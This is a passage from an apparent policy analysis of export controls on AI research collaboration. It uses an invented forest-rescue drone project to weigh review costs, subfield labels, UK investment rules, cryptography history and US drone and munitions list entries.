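Premise 3 depends on foreign availability. For a machine part, officials would ask whether another supplier makes something comparable and can deliver enough of it. Quantity hardly matters for software, because one copy is enough. The useful questions are whether anyone else has something as good and would share it, and how long the restricted party would need to develop it alone.

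China can develop a great deal alone. Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending* reports that China overtook the United States in its share of the 1% most-cited papers in 2019, and now at least matches American spending on research and development. The gap in AI is small. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the leading American model 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between their answers, so it does not measure how well either country's AI flies drones.

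Denying knowledge to a country that already has it achieves nothing. If Chinese researchers lead in some part of drone control, a safeguard could even leave the foreign partner worse off, because it could no longer see the best work. The Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness In US Research Collaboration* argues that an exclusive focus on security has sharply reduced cooperation even though China now works at the frontier of many fields. Where the two sides are roughly level, a safeguard might delay the other side by a few weeks. It would achieve most where one laboratory has something unusual, such as a large private set of flight recordings or a control policy that nobody else has matched.

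National rankings are too coarse to identify such cases, because a country can lead the world in citations and still lack a particular data set. CGTRI's support for work by British academics may also suggest that China could not get everything at home. The academics may have had skills that CGTRI could not easily find in China, or they may have joined Chinese projects that it was already funding. The second explanation would fit MI5's warning that some academics did not know who was paying.

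Even a temporary advantage can be worth protecting. Suppose a navigation method will be useful to an army for five years before something better replaces it, and the army needs six months to reproduce it. If the harm builds up evenly over the five years, withholding the method prevents a tenth of the harm. If the method would be useful for only two years, the same delay prevents a quarter. But the rapid progress that makes a method obsolete sooner can also help the army reproduce it sooner.

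### The harm prevented and the research lost

Premise 4 is the hardest to settle, because neither side of the comparison has been measured well. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), the proceedings of an American workshop, includes a call for better measures of both the threat from Chinese interference and the benefits of collaboration. It also includes a warning that what benefits a researcher, such as extra money or students, may not benefit the researcher's university or country. Universities therefore cannot settle premise 4 just by asking their staff whether a partnership is useful.

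There is some evidence that collaboration has wider benefits. Wagner's *The Trap of Securitizing Science* found that joint US–China papers attract more citations than papers by either country alone. This does not prove that collaboration improves research, since strong researchers may find foreign partners more easily, and papers with authors in two countries may reach more readers. Studies of how research changed after governments imposed restrictions provide more direct evidence of the harm.

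In November 2026, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published an exchange among experts titled *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* The experts disagree, as do people in the wider debate, about whether the United States should become more open or more closed to China in science.

Those who favour more restriction say that openness depends on reciprocity. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the House Select Committee on the CCP argues that openness in democracies rests on mutual trust, while Chinese institutions work within a state-directed system that serves military and economic priorities. If so, a Chinese colleague's good intentions offer limited protection, because the state may use the results anyway.

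On the other side, Coplin, an academic quoted by ABC News, agrees that federal money should not advance China's military capabilities, but she wants more discussion of what is not a security issue and of the damage that excessive security measures can do. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* notes that American policymakers once valued collaboration as a way to expose their own researchers to the latest problems, data sets and approaches.

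McFaul takes a middle position in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*. He supports limits on technology that threatens American security but opposes complete separation. He argues that even in AI, some contact between American and Chinese researchers is better than two disconnected blocs.

Both main arguments are too general to decide individual cases. The point about China's political system applies equally to a project on drone navigation and one on crop disease. The average benefits of collaboration do not show that a particular risky project is worthwhile. Officials need a way to compare the risk and cost of each project.

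### When a review is worth its cost

The four premises can be combined into one test. A review, or any other control, is worthwhile if

p × d × H > c

- p is the chance of a harmful transfer that the recipient could not have replaced from another source.
- d is the share of the harm that the control would avert.
- H is the size of the harm.
- c is the cost of the control, including any research lost.

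Foreign availability could affect both p and d. To avoid counting it twice, p here covers whether the recipient could get an equivalent at the time of the transfer, and d allows for the recipient catching up later.

The following numbers for the forest-drone project are invented. There is a 5% chance that someone will put the private flight data and trained policy to harmful use, and a 20% chance that this user could not have obtained an equivalent elsewhere, so p is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. H is £5 million. A review would catch half of the harmful transfers, and withholding the material would avert 60% of the harm in those cases, so d is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The review costs £4,000 in staff time, delays and occasional needless restrictions.

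The public algorithm differs only in that there is a 99.8% chance the user could get it elsewhere, so p falls to 0.0001. Banning the whole project would stop every transfer from it, raising d to 0.6, but would cost £400,000 in lost research.

| Control (all numbers invented) | p | d | Harm averted (p × d × H) | Cost (c) | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the public algorithm | 0.0001 | 0.3 | £150 | £4,000 | No |
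| Review of the private data and trained policy | 0.01 | 0.3 | £15,000 | £4,000 | Yes |
| Ban on the whole project | 0.01 | 0.6 | £30,000 | £400,000 | No |

Halving p, d or H would halve the harm averted, so the term that varies most between cases matters most. In this example, that term is p, which is a hundred times higher for the private material than for the public algorithm, enough to change the answer. The review is worthwhile if p is above about 1 in 375, whereas the ban is worthwhile only if p is above 13%. The value of d makes little difference to whether the private material is worth reviewing. Even if the review averted only a tenth of the harm, the £5,000 benefit would still exceed the cost.

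A much larger H would change both "No" answers. If misuse would cause £5 billion of harm instead of £5 million, both the ban and a review of the public algorithm would be worthwhile. People who expect catastrophic misuse can therefore accept the same test and still favour much broader controls. The test gives little guidance when nobody can estimate the harm to within a factor of a thousand.

Estimates of p may also depend on how reviewers feel about the partner's country. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* summarises an experiment in which people judged research proposals with either a Chinese or a German partner. Among 1,249 American policymakers and foreign-policy experts, 28% unconditionally supported the Chinese version and 68% the German one. Scientists also favoured the German version, including those who had worked with researchers in China.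 The gap appeared in all four fields tested, including robotics.

Some of that gap may be justified, since Germany is an American ally and military misuse may be less likely. But a reviewer who starts from a general impression of the country could easily overlook whether the material is already available. Estimating the two parts of p separately, as in the example, makes that mistake less likely. The partner's identity is relevant to the chance of misuse, but a reviewer can often check whether similar data or a similar policy is already public without considering the partner.

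## Controls defined by research method or subfield

The simplest rule for AI research requires a licence to share anything in a named subfield with certain countries. Officials would not have to estimate the harm from each project or ask what the partner could get elsewhere. The US Commerce Department made the clearest attempt at such a rule in November 2018.

### The November 2018 notice

Earlier that year, Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act. Section 1758 of the act requires the government to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and missing from the existing control lists. Congress defined neither kind of technology. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2021), who ran export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, says Congress also left "national security"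 undefined for this purpose.

The act does require officials to weigh three factors before they impose a control:

- how far other countries have developed the technology
- what the control would do to its development in the United States
- how well the control would limit its spread abroad

For any technology they identify, officials must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under an arms embargo, so sending it any AI technology on the list would have needed a licence.

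The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) began the search for emerging technologies to control. It was an advance notice, which requests comments but imposes no controls. It listed 14 broad categories, including AI, which had 11 headings. Five were methods: neural networks, genetic computation, reinforcement learning, expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists) and planning. Three were problems that many methods can address: computer vision, speech processing and natural language processing. Only one heading, the manipulation of audio and video, came close to describing a use. The remaining two were AI cloud technologies and AI chips.

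The forest-drone project would have come under at least six of the notice's headings: reinforcement learning, neural networks and computer vision, and, in other categories, micro-drones, navigation technology, and modelling and simulation.

Commerce said it did not want to extend its authority to anything outside the existing rules, such as fundamental research, so a reinforcement-learning paper meant for publication would have stayed uncontrolled. The headings mattered for work that researchers or their sponsors planned to keep private, which in AI often means work with companies. In Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research*, Stanford's director of export compliance said that Stanford, Harvard and MIT refuse export-controlled work so that students of every nationality can take part. A wide AI control might therefore have ended some industry projects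 at those universities even if no official had refused a licence.

### The public response

Commerce extended its one-month comment period to 10 January 2019 and received 246 responses. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton's summary, *What Is On The Horizon For Export Controls on “Emerging Technologies”?* (2019), found broad agreement among the main commenters that controls should depend on particular applications, end uses or end users, and not on technologies as such. These commenters also wanted Commerce to name the military need behind each control.

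Many commenters objected to the word "emerging". The digital-rights group CDT (2019) repeated another commenter's point that expert systems had been in use for almost 40 years and that parts of natural language processing dated from the 1950s. Companies and universities had an interest in fewer controls, but those dates can be checked independently.

In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommended controlling the machines that make AI chips, because they are large, expensive and built by a few firms in democratic countries (Matheny, 2019). The centre considered AI software a poor target because it is easy to copy or steal, and no regulator could practically list all the algorithms, architectures, weights and data sets used in AI research. It made an exception for narrow products that invite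 misuse by authoritarian states, such as tools for automated censorship.

Some security analysts were more sympathetic to the notice. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that controls can help the United States keep its lead in technologies that are hard to replicate. Reinforcement learning is not hard to replicate, since its main algorithms are public.

### What happened to the list

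Commerce never adopted the eleven headings as controls. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a paper for a congressional advisory commission, found no finished list more than two years after the notice. The department had put a temporary control on one narrow kind of software for analysing geospatial images. In June 2020 it issued its first official set of "emerging technologies", 24 items connected with chemical and biological weapons. These did not seem to come directly from the categories in the notice.

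Later additions were just as specific. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* lists the four technologies added in August 2022: two semiconductor materials, design software for one advanced type of transistor, and a combustion technology for gas turbines. It is much easier for an engineer to determine whether a product contains gallium oxide, one of the two materials, than to say where reinforcement learning ends and ordinary control engineering begins.

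The department also stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed rule on marine toxins, explained that the sorting had sometimes delayed controls. The toxins were natural and long known, but the methods for making them were new. Since then the department has called everything it identifies under the act a "Section 1758 technology".

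Observers disagree about why so little AI software reached the list. Rafaelof blamed the department for failing to carry out its duties. Cremean (*AI Export Controls*, 2025) thinks agencies held back because most software controls would not work. Controls on hardware went much further, beginning with advanced chips in October 2022. In January 2025, Commerce issued a rule covering some of the most advanced models with private weights, but announced in May that it would rescind it.

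The missing list made foreign investment harder to screen. American law requires foreign investors to notify the government of certain deals involving "critical technologies", which include any that the Commerce Department identifies under Section 1758. Rafaelof cites an estimate that foreign investors put just over $17 billion into American AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020. A clear definition of the relevant AI would probably have made notification mandatory for some of those deals. The government could still examine unreported deals, but it had to find them first.

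### Why a method is a poor guide to use

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, also written for the Georgetown centre, Flynn (2020) compares general AI software to a machinist's shop, which can make many specialised tools but is not itself one of them. A general learning algorithm likewise does nothing useful until someone trains it on data for a particular task. Flynn would leave general software uncontrolled and control some specialised items, such as trained algorithms with a military use and militarily sensitive data sets, which Flynn thought existing rules already covered.

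In the forest-drone project, PPO is a general-purpose learning algorithm, and the trained policy is a product made with it for a specific task. A licence requirement for reinforcement learning would treat the two alike, and would treat both the same as a reinforcement-learning program that schedules lifts or plays chess.

Wolf reaches a similar conclusion from experience writing control lists. Officials who want to control missiles can list the components, software and know-how that a missile needs. They cannot do that with "artificial intelligence", because much of it is know-how that researchers around the world create and exchange daily using widely available items. Listing a whole subfield also lets officials choose what to control without first deciding what they want to prevent, which Wolf considers necessary.

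The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 states agree on a common list of dual-use goods, has criteria for listing an item that include whether non-members can supply it, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether it can be specified clearly and objectively. Reinforcement learning meets these three criteria poorly because China, which is not a member, has many researchers in the field, researchers share code over the internet, and the boundary of the subfield is vague.

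Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) also argue, in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, that the United States lacks the market power to deny rivals most components of AI, with chip-making as the main exception. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies could deny the Soviet Union radar equipment and aero-engines because American firms led in making them. They also note that some of what a rival wants is intuition and skill, which tempts governments to restrict people and conversations. Such restrictions could hurt American research more than anyone else's, because more than half of the top AI researchers working in the United States were foreign nationals when the paper appeared.

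These arguments overlap and come from connected people, so they should count as one well-developed argument rather than three independent findings. Flynn and Matheny worked at the same centre, and Leung and colleagues thank Flynn for comments. Cremean later applied the act's three factors to AI software and also found that controls would have limited effect, but would keep the option of controlling complex, privately held systems that other countries are unlikely to match.

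### The case for a crude label

Defining controls by research method has practical advantages that the machinist's-shop argument does not address. A university administrator can usually tell from an abstract whether a project uses reinforcement learning. Judging whether the project might help an army takes expertise, and the applicant has an incentive to describe the work as harmless. An applicant can write "search and rescue" on a form more easily than they can change the method a whole project depends on.

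Controls defined by subfield can also apply before a military use is known. A rule based on military use may come too late if that use becomes clear only after the knowledge has spread. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) criticised export-control officials for waiting until an emerging technology was already being turned into weapons. However, its main example was advanced semiconductors, which China could not make without equipment and know-how from a few democracies. Early controls are much more useful in that case than for an algorithm that anyone can download.

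A control defined by a research label is easier to evade than it looks. Matheny warned that the vagueness of "AI" would lead conscientious researchers to share less than the law allowed and brazen ones to exploit the ambiguity. Reinforcement learning is a narrower term, but it overlaps with optimal control, an older branch of engineering also concerned with choosing actions to optimise an objective. An author could often describe the same work in either vocabulary.

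Researchers can also change the method and keep the capability. Two teams have trained drones to fly at high speed without reinforcement learning. In 2021 a team at the University of Zurich flew a drone through forests and other cluttered places at up to 10 metres per second. Its policy had learned in simulation by imitating an expert program that had full knowledge of the obstacles. In 2025 a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in China reported flights at up to 20 metres per second. It had trained its policy by using a simplified model of the drone's physics to calculate directly how each change to the network would alter the flight.

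The real advantage of a method or subfield label is that it takes little work to apply. This advantage matters less when the label covers many harmless projects for each sensitive one.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval, allow an exact comparison of controls. Precision is the share of covered work that is sensitive, and recall is the share of all sensitive work that the control covers.

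precision = sensitive items covered ÷ all items covered

recall = sensitive items covered ÷ all sensitive items

An overbroad rule has low precision. A rule that covered all of science, for example, would have perfect recall but very low precision. Narrowing it to a single dangerous project would make its precision perfect but might leave it with almost no recall.

Suppose researchers in two countries write 10,000 joint AI papers, and 200 of them involve something sensitive, such as private data or a trained model with a clear military use. These numbers are invented. A reinforcement-learning label covers 1,500 of the papers, 60 of them sensitive. Officials then add a purpose test that keeps only work on, say, moving vehicles through places where satellite positioning fails. That leaves 150 papers, 50 of them sensitive.

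| Rule (all numbers invented) | Papers covered | Sensitive papers covered | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven AI headings | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,500 | 60 | 4% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning plus purpose | 150 | 50 | 33% | 25% |

The label alone does little better than chance at identifying sensitive papers. Of the papers the rule covers, 4% are sensitive, or one for every 24 harmless papers, compared with 2% of all papers. The rule also misses 140 sensitive papers because they use other methods. Adding more subfields would cover those papers but would lower precision towards 2%, as the first row of the table shows.

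Officials who use the purpose test instead of the label alone miss ten more sensitive papers but avoid reviewing 1,340 harmless ones. If each full review costs £4,000, as in the earlier forest-drone example, reviewing 1,350 fewer papers saves £5.4 million. The label alone would be the better rule only if catching each of those ten papers were worth more than £540,000. Applying the purpose test to all 1,500 papers would use up part of the saving, but leaving aside the ten missed papers, the test would still save money overall if it cost less than £3,600 a paper.

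Evasion lowers these figures, and it can hurt the purpose test more than the label. If researchers switched to another method or vocabulary in 20 sensitive papers, the label would cover 1,480 papers, 40 of them sensitive, so its precision would fall to 2.7% and its recall to 20%. If instead half of the 50 sensitive papers that pass the purpose test had misleading descriptions, the combined rule would cover 125 papers, 25 of them sensitive. Its recall would fall to 12.5%, a serious loss, but with precision at 20%, officials would still find one sensitive paper in every five they reviewed.

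Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI collaborations, so the invented case shows only how the arithmetic works. To measure them, experts would have to judge a random sample of papers without knowing which rule covered each one. A government that proposed a label without such a sample would be guessing at the label's precision.

### From method to method plus purpose in UK law

Britain has already narrowed a legal definition of AI to specific purposes, although the law covers buying companies, not sharing research. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers need approval before taking certain stakes in businesses that work in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. The government's first proposal, in November 2020, defined AI very broadly. After complaints that this would include much of the economy, ministers limited the definition in March 2021 to AI used for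 three purposes.

The regulations that took effect in January 2022 define AI in two steps. First, AI is technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, to interpret data in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and to make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a specific objective. This would include most modern machine learning. The second step does most of the narrowing. A business must notify only if it does research on AI, or develops or produces something that uses AI, for at least one of these purposes:

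- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

A company formed to sell the forest drone's software would probably qualify through robotics, but one that used reinforcement learning to set supermarket prices would not. The purposes are still broad, since "identifying objects" includes sorting fruit as well as finding tanks. Adding a purpose makes a definition more precise only to the extent that the purpose is specific.

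The UK government is changing the wording again. Its consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), reports 25 comments on the AI definition. Some commenters thought that even the revised draft would cover routine, low-risk business. Ministers agreed to exclude companies that only use licensed AI or adapt it for routine purposes, and to focus on those that create or modify AI systems. The changes need new regulations, which ministers had not yet put before Parliament when they published the response in March. The 2021 wording applies until those regulations take effect.

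A broad definition does less harm in the screening of company sales than it would in an export law. Companies are rarely sold, and the government clears most notified deals within 30 working days, so the definition adds about a month to an occasional sale. In an export law, the same definition could interrupt a research project dozens of times, because two laboratories working together can exchange code every week.

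### Cryptography, 1976 to 2000

The United States has tried before to restrict a mathematical subfield, cryptography. Until the 1970s, government agencies did most of the serious research on codes and kept it secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Researchers at MIT produced a practical version, RSA, the next year.

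In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to the main professional society for electrical engineers to warn that its conferences and journals on cryptography could break arms-export rules. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, still gave a talk that October, and he presented his students' work himself on the advice of the university's lawyers. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted it within months after protests. The same year, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the arms-export rules to stop scientists publishing their own ideas was unconstitutional. By 1981 the NSA had settled for a voluntary scheme in which authors could send it papers before publication.

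Controls on encryption products lasted much longer. For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were very short, often 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. In 1995 a researcher in France used his institute's idle machines to search for the key to a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser, and found it in eight days.

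Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Supporters later printed the source code of a new version as books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the US government removed most of the restrictions on retail products and published source code.

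Leung and colleagues conclude that the controls failed to stop cryptographic products from spreading and cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. They are right about the final result, but the controls did delay the spread somewhat. Millions of people outside the United States used weak encryption for years because American browsers offered them nothing stronger, which presumably helped intelligence agencies. The weak versions also outlived the policy. In 2015, researchers showed that many websites still supported export-grade encryption and that attackers could make them fall back on it.

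The history of cryptography controls is evidence against controlling a research subfield. The attempt to restrict cryptography research lasted about five years and ended in a voluntary scheme, while the product controls, which applied to a few large companies, had an effect for much longer. Cryptography should also have been easier to define than an AI subfield. Encryption software is named for what it does, which is hide information, whereas "reinforcement learning" describes only how software was trained.

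The comparison with encryption is less useful for trained models. A competent programmer can write an encryption program from a published description. A model trained on private flight data is harder to rebuild from a paper, so withholding it might cause a longer delay than withholding a cipher did.

### General models and specialised work

Defining controls by subfield relies on the assumption that a capability comes from an identifiable branch of research, which recent robots make less certain. In March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a version of its general Gemini model that controls a robot using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. A month later the start-up Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a similar model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. These models combine computer vision, language processing and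 robotics, and learn movement mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations.

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a newer model improved by practicing on real robots. This more than doubled how much work the robots finished in a given time on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso. A reinforcement-learning label would have covered the November model but not the April one, although both were general models for household and similar work. Officials could cover both with "computer vision" or "neural networks", but those labels would also cover much of AI research.

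General models also weaken Flynn's comparison. Flynn wrote in 2020 that each tool from the machinist's shop could serve only one narrow purpose, which was a fair description then. But a model that can learn new tasks from a modest number of demonstrations is both a finished tool and a workshop. A rule that covers only narrow, application-specific software could therefore miss some of the most useful systems, just as a method label does.

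Drone flight has changed less. The Delft racing policy, the under-canopy inspection drone and the outdoor navigation policy by Dutta and colleagues, all published in 2026, use reinforcement learning. That label still covers much of the relevant research on fast, low-level control with a small onboard computer. Gemini Robotics and the Physical Intelligence models mostly move robot arms, so they are weak evidence about what will fly a drone between trees, though better evidence about the software that might one day determine where the drone goes.

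### A reinforcement-learning label on the forest drone

A licence requirement for reinforcement learning would apply to nearly everything the two universities do together, from debugging PPO to rewriting the reward function. Licensing most of that work would bring no security benefit, because PPO is public. Officials could protect the private flight data and the trained policy by naming them in a rule that doesn't mention the training method.

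A control defined by training method can treat two drones with the same capability differently. One laboratory could need a licence to share a policy that flies a drone through a forest, while another could train a drone to do the same by imitation and share its policy without a licence, even though both drones would be equally useful to an army.

The label "reinforcement learning" is therefore a bad basis for requiring a licence. It could still help a university office with hundreds of projects decide which to ask about first, as long as listing it on a form led only to a short question about what the trained system is for and what the partner will receive. The office would need to ask the imitation-learning laboratory the same question.

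## Controls defined by what software, data or a trained model is made to do

Most entries on an export-control list specify an item and a level of performance, but not the method used to develop it. An entry for drones covers aircraft that can stay in the air for a certain time, whether developers wrote the software by hand or trained it through reinforcement learning or imitation. The entry covers software, data and know-how only if they help someone make or run the listed item. For the forest drone, officials must first decide whether the drone itself is listed, and then how closely each part of the project is tied to it.

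### How a list entry works

The US code for civilian drones is 9A012. The 9 stands for aerospace and propulsion, and the A for finished equipment. A D in place of the A stands for related software, and an E for technology, which legally means technical information. The EU numbers its list the same way. Each US entry also gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, which determine which destinations need a licence.

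An entry covers software that was "specially designed" or modified for the development, production or use of the listed item. In the US arms regulations, eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed* applies the term to software with "properties peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels". The dual-use regulations use similar wording. It goes back to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), which proposed a common definition for both sets of rules, as far as possible.

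The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* uses a garage-door opener as an example. Entry 1A007 covers equipment that sets off explosives by an electrical signal, and a garage-door opener could send such a signal. But its range is short and its encoding is simpler than a detonator usually needs, so it does not count as specially designed. To count, an item must have some property that the controlled function depends on, and the possibility of misuse is not enough.

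American rules then release some of the software that this first step catches. Software is released if its developer made it for no particular type of product, or knowingly made it for both sensitive and ordinary products. The developer needs documents from the time of development to prove this, such as first design notes that say the software is "for any small aircraft". Another release depends on comparing the software with an equivalent already in production for ordinary products. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary*, the comparison includes the design, logic flow and algorithms. It works poorly for neural networks, since two policies can share an architecture and a training algorithm and still behave quite differently.

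Technology, by contrast, comes under an entry only if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance, characteristics or functions. A general aerodynamics textbook helps drone designers but is not required in this sense. Under the General Technology Note, printed in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774*, required information stays controlled even when someone applies it to a less sensitive product. Know-how that extended one drone's flight time to four hours could still need a licence if a partner wanted it for a one-hour drone.

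A trained policy could count as either software or technology. It runs on a drone like any program, but it is also a set of numbers produced by training. The US Commerce Department's January 2025 control on the weights of very large models classified them as technology. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann allows for either classification and adds that states differ in how strictly they read "specially designed". Two universities in different countries could therefore get different answers about the same trained policy.

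### The civilian drone entry since August 2026

Commerce rewrote its drone entry twice in 2026. In January, an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let exporters send commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a licence, because so many were on sale elsewhere. In August, a final rule, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), raised the threshold for national-security controls from 30 minutes' endurance to three hours and dropped a test of how well a drone handles gusts. Fox (2026) explains in *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* that drones at the old thresholds had become easy to buy around the world.

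The entry covers drones designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's natural sight. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* and an August briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini describe how it now works:

- A drone with under three hours' endurance and under 300 km range needs no licence for most destinations. The exceptions are Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine.
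- A drone with three hours' endurance or more needs a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the UK.
- A drone with certain high-performance thermal cameras, lasers, radars or motion sensors needs the same licence, however short its flights.
- A drone with a range of 300 km or more also comes under missile-technology controls, whatever it carries.

The forest drone is small and runs on a battery, so it would probably belong in the first group. But a rescue team would want a good thermal camera to find people at night, and some of the best are on the list. Fitting one of those would move the drone into the third group, even if the team did not retrain the flight policy. Wilson Sonsini notes that software and technology tied to drones with listed sensors also stay under national-security controls. According to the reason Steptoe quotes, this part of the rule is meant to stop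 adversaries from buying cheap drones to remove the expensive equipment.

The August rule, which Commerce presented as a relaxation, put some drones on the list for the first time. Wilson Sonsini explains that a short-endurance drone that missed the technical criteria previously fell into a residual category, even if it could fly out of sight. Commerce now lists it by name, along with some of its software and technology. In CustomsMobile's late-August copy of *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, the corresponding software and technology entries fall under the restrictions on military users and uses. An American university with a Chinese partner would need to check more carefully than before that no military user was involved.

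The partner's government may also still apply the old thresholds, which came from the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list. The American university might then be free to send its partner drone software that the partner would need a licence to send back.

### The forest project from algorithm to finished drone

SIPRI suggests that exporters look for signs of purpose at each stage of building an AI system. There are very few at the first stage. A basic learning algorithm such as PPO has so many applications that it is usually not "required" for a listed item, even if a finished model trained with it needs a licence.

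Raw data does not give anyone a capability by itself, according to SIPRI, but people select, label, structure and add to it, and each step brings the data set closer to what they want the model to do. It is much easier to infer the purpose of a set of woodland images in which someone has marked every camouflaged vehicle than that of a log of motor speeds and tilt angles. Many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission it, which makes such sets easier to classify.

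This stage fits reinforcement learning less well because the policy generates most of its experience in simulation and nobody labels it. The reward function is the nearest equivalent to the labels. A reviewer trying to determine the forest policy's purpose would learn more from the few lines of code that award and deduct points than from gigabytes of flight recordings.

At the third stage, the question is how far the trained model gives a listed item its controlled characteristics. For the forest drone's entry, these are endurance and flight beyond the operator's sight. The trained policy does not improve the drone's endurance. It does help the drone fly out of sight, but an ordinary autopilot with satellite positioning can do that over open ground. An exporter could therefore argue that the policy is not "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. An official could answer that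 nothing else on board would get the drone through a wood, or could more simply rely on the separate entries that cover software for operating a listed drone. The policy is probably the first thing the two universities would make that falls under the American list, although at the list's lowest level of control.

Integration, the last stage, connects the model to a particular machine and its equipment, and it gives the most evidence of what the model is made to do. SIPRI advises checking whether the combined system can perform tasks with a high potential for misuse. The same model raises more concern on a drone with a grenade release mechanism than on one carrying a camera and a first-aid kit.

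The table shows how the American tests apply to the unpublished parts of the project. A licensing officer could disagree with some of these judgements, and an exporter who is unsure can ask Commerce for a formal classification.

| Part of the project | Likely position for a short-endurance rescue drone | Change that could tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm (PPO) | Not covered | None likely |
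| Simulator | General drone physics not covered; a detailed model of this airframe might be, at the lowest level | Copying the weapon or crew station of a military aircraft |
| Reward function | Probably not covered | Points for evading an enemy |
| Flight data | Mostly not covered | Data needed to develop a drone with listed sensors |
| Trained policy | Probably covered, at the lowest level | Adapting it for a longer-endurance or military drone |
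| Know-how | General skill not covered | Helping the partner develop a more tightly controlled drone |

### Swarms, threats and weapons

Military drones and their control systems come under a separate list, the State Department's US Munitions List. Exporters need permission to send listed items to almost any foreign recipient. The July 2026 text of the list, on the government's eCFR site, contains several entries that could cover a university project even if it doesn't build a weapon.

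The most important entry is on swarming. It covers flight-control systems for drones that interact without human input to avoid collisions and fly in formation, and that can adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment" or, if armed, coordinate their targeting. The entry has no "specially designed" test and does not mention military purpose. Rescuers have good reason to use several drones at once, because six can search a wood faster than one. If the two universities trained a group of drones to keep formation, avoid each other and reroute around a blocked path, the entry might cover the result. That depends largely on how the slash in "operational/threat" is read. A rescue swarm could qualify if either kind of change is enough, but not if "threat" limits the whole phrase.

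Another entry covers "threat-adaptive" flight control, which changes an aircraft's path without a pilot's input to reduce the risk from hostile threats. The forest policy is outside this entry because trees are not hostile threats. If a student adds a simulated gun to the training environment and a penalty for flying into its line of fire, the resulting policy has the function that the entry describes, even though the algorithm, network and airframe are unchanged. Here a control defined by function can separate two uses of reinforcement learning that a method label would treat alike.

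The list also covers armed drones, drones specially designed to deliver munitions, and drones specially designed to carry other equipment on the list. Other drones made for military use fall under Commerce entry 9A610. Steptoe reports that Commerce wants exporters to review a drone under that entry if it has even one minor feature that its maker added for a military customer and that a civilian version would not have.

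Whether an item is controlled can depend on who funded it as well as on its design. The Munitions List covers developmental aircraft funded by the Defense Department, but exempts those that the contract identifies as for both civil and military use. A clause in a research contract could therefore determine whether an experimental drone is on the list.

For ground vehicles, the eCFR text covers kits specially designed to make listed military vehicles driverless, if the kits include steering, acceleration and braking, and a control system. A delivery robot's software would not qualify just because it steers and brakes, but much the same software could if it were adapted for an armoured personnel carrier and installed in such a kit. The list also covers technical data and assistance directly related to any of these systems, so a researcher might need permission to explain the work as well as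 to send the files.

### The geospatial software control

The United States has written one dual-use control specifically for a type of AI software. It took effect on 6 January 2020, and Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) calls it the first of its kind.

The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network often used on images, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of positions in space, such as a laser scanner produces. The software had to do all four of the following:

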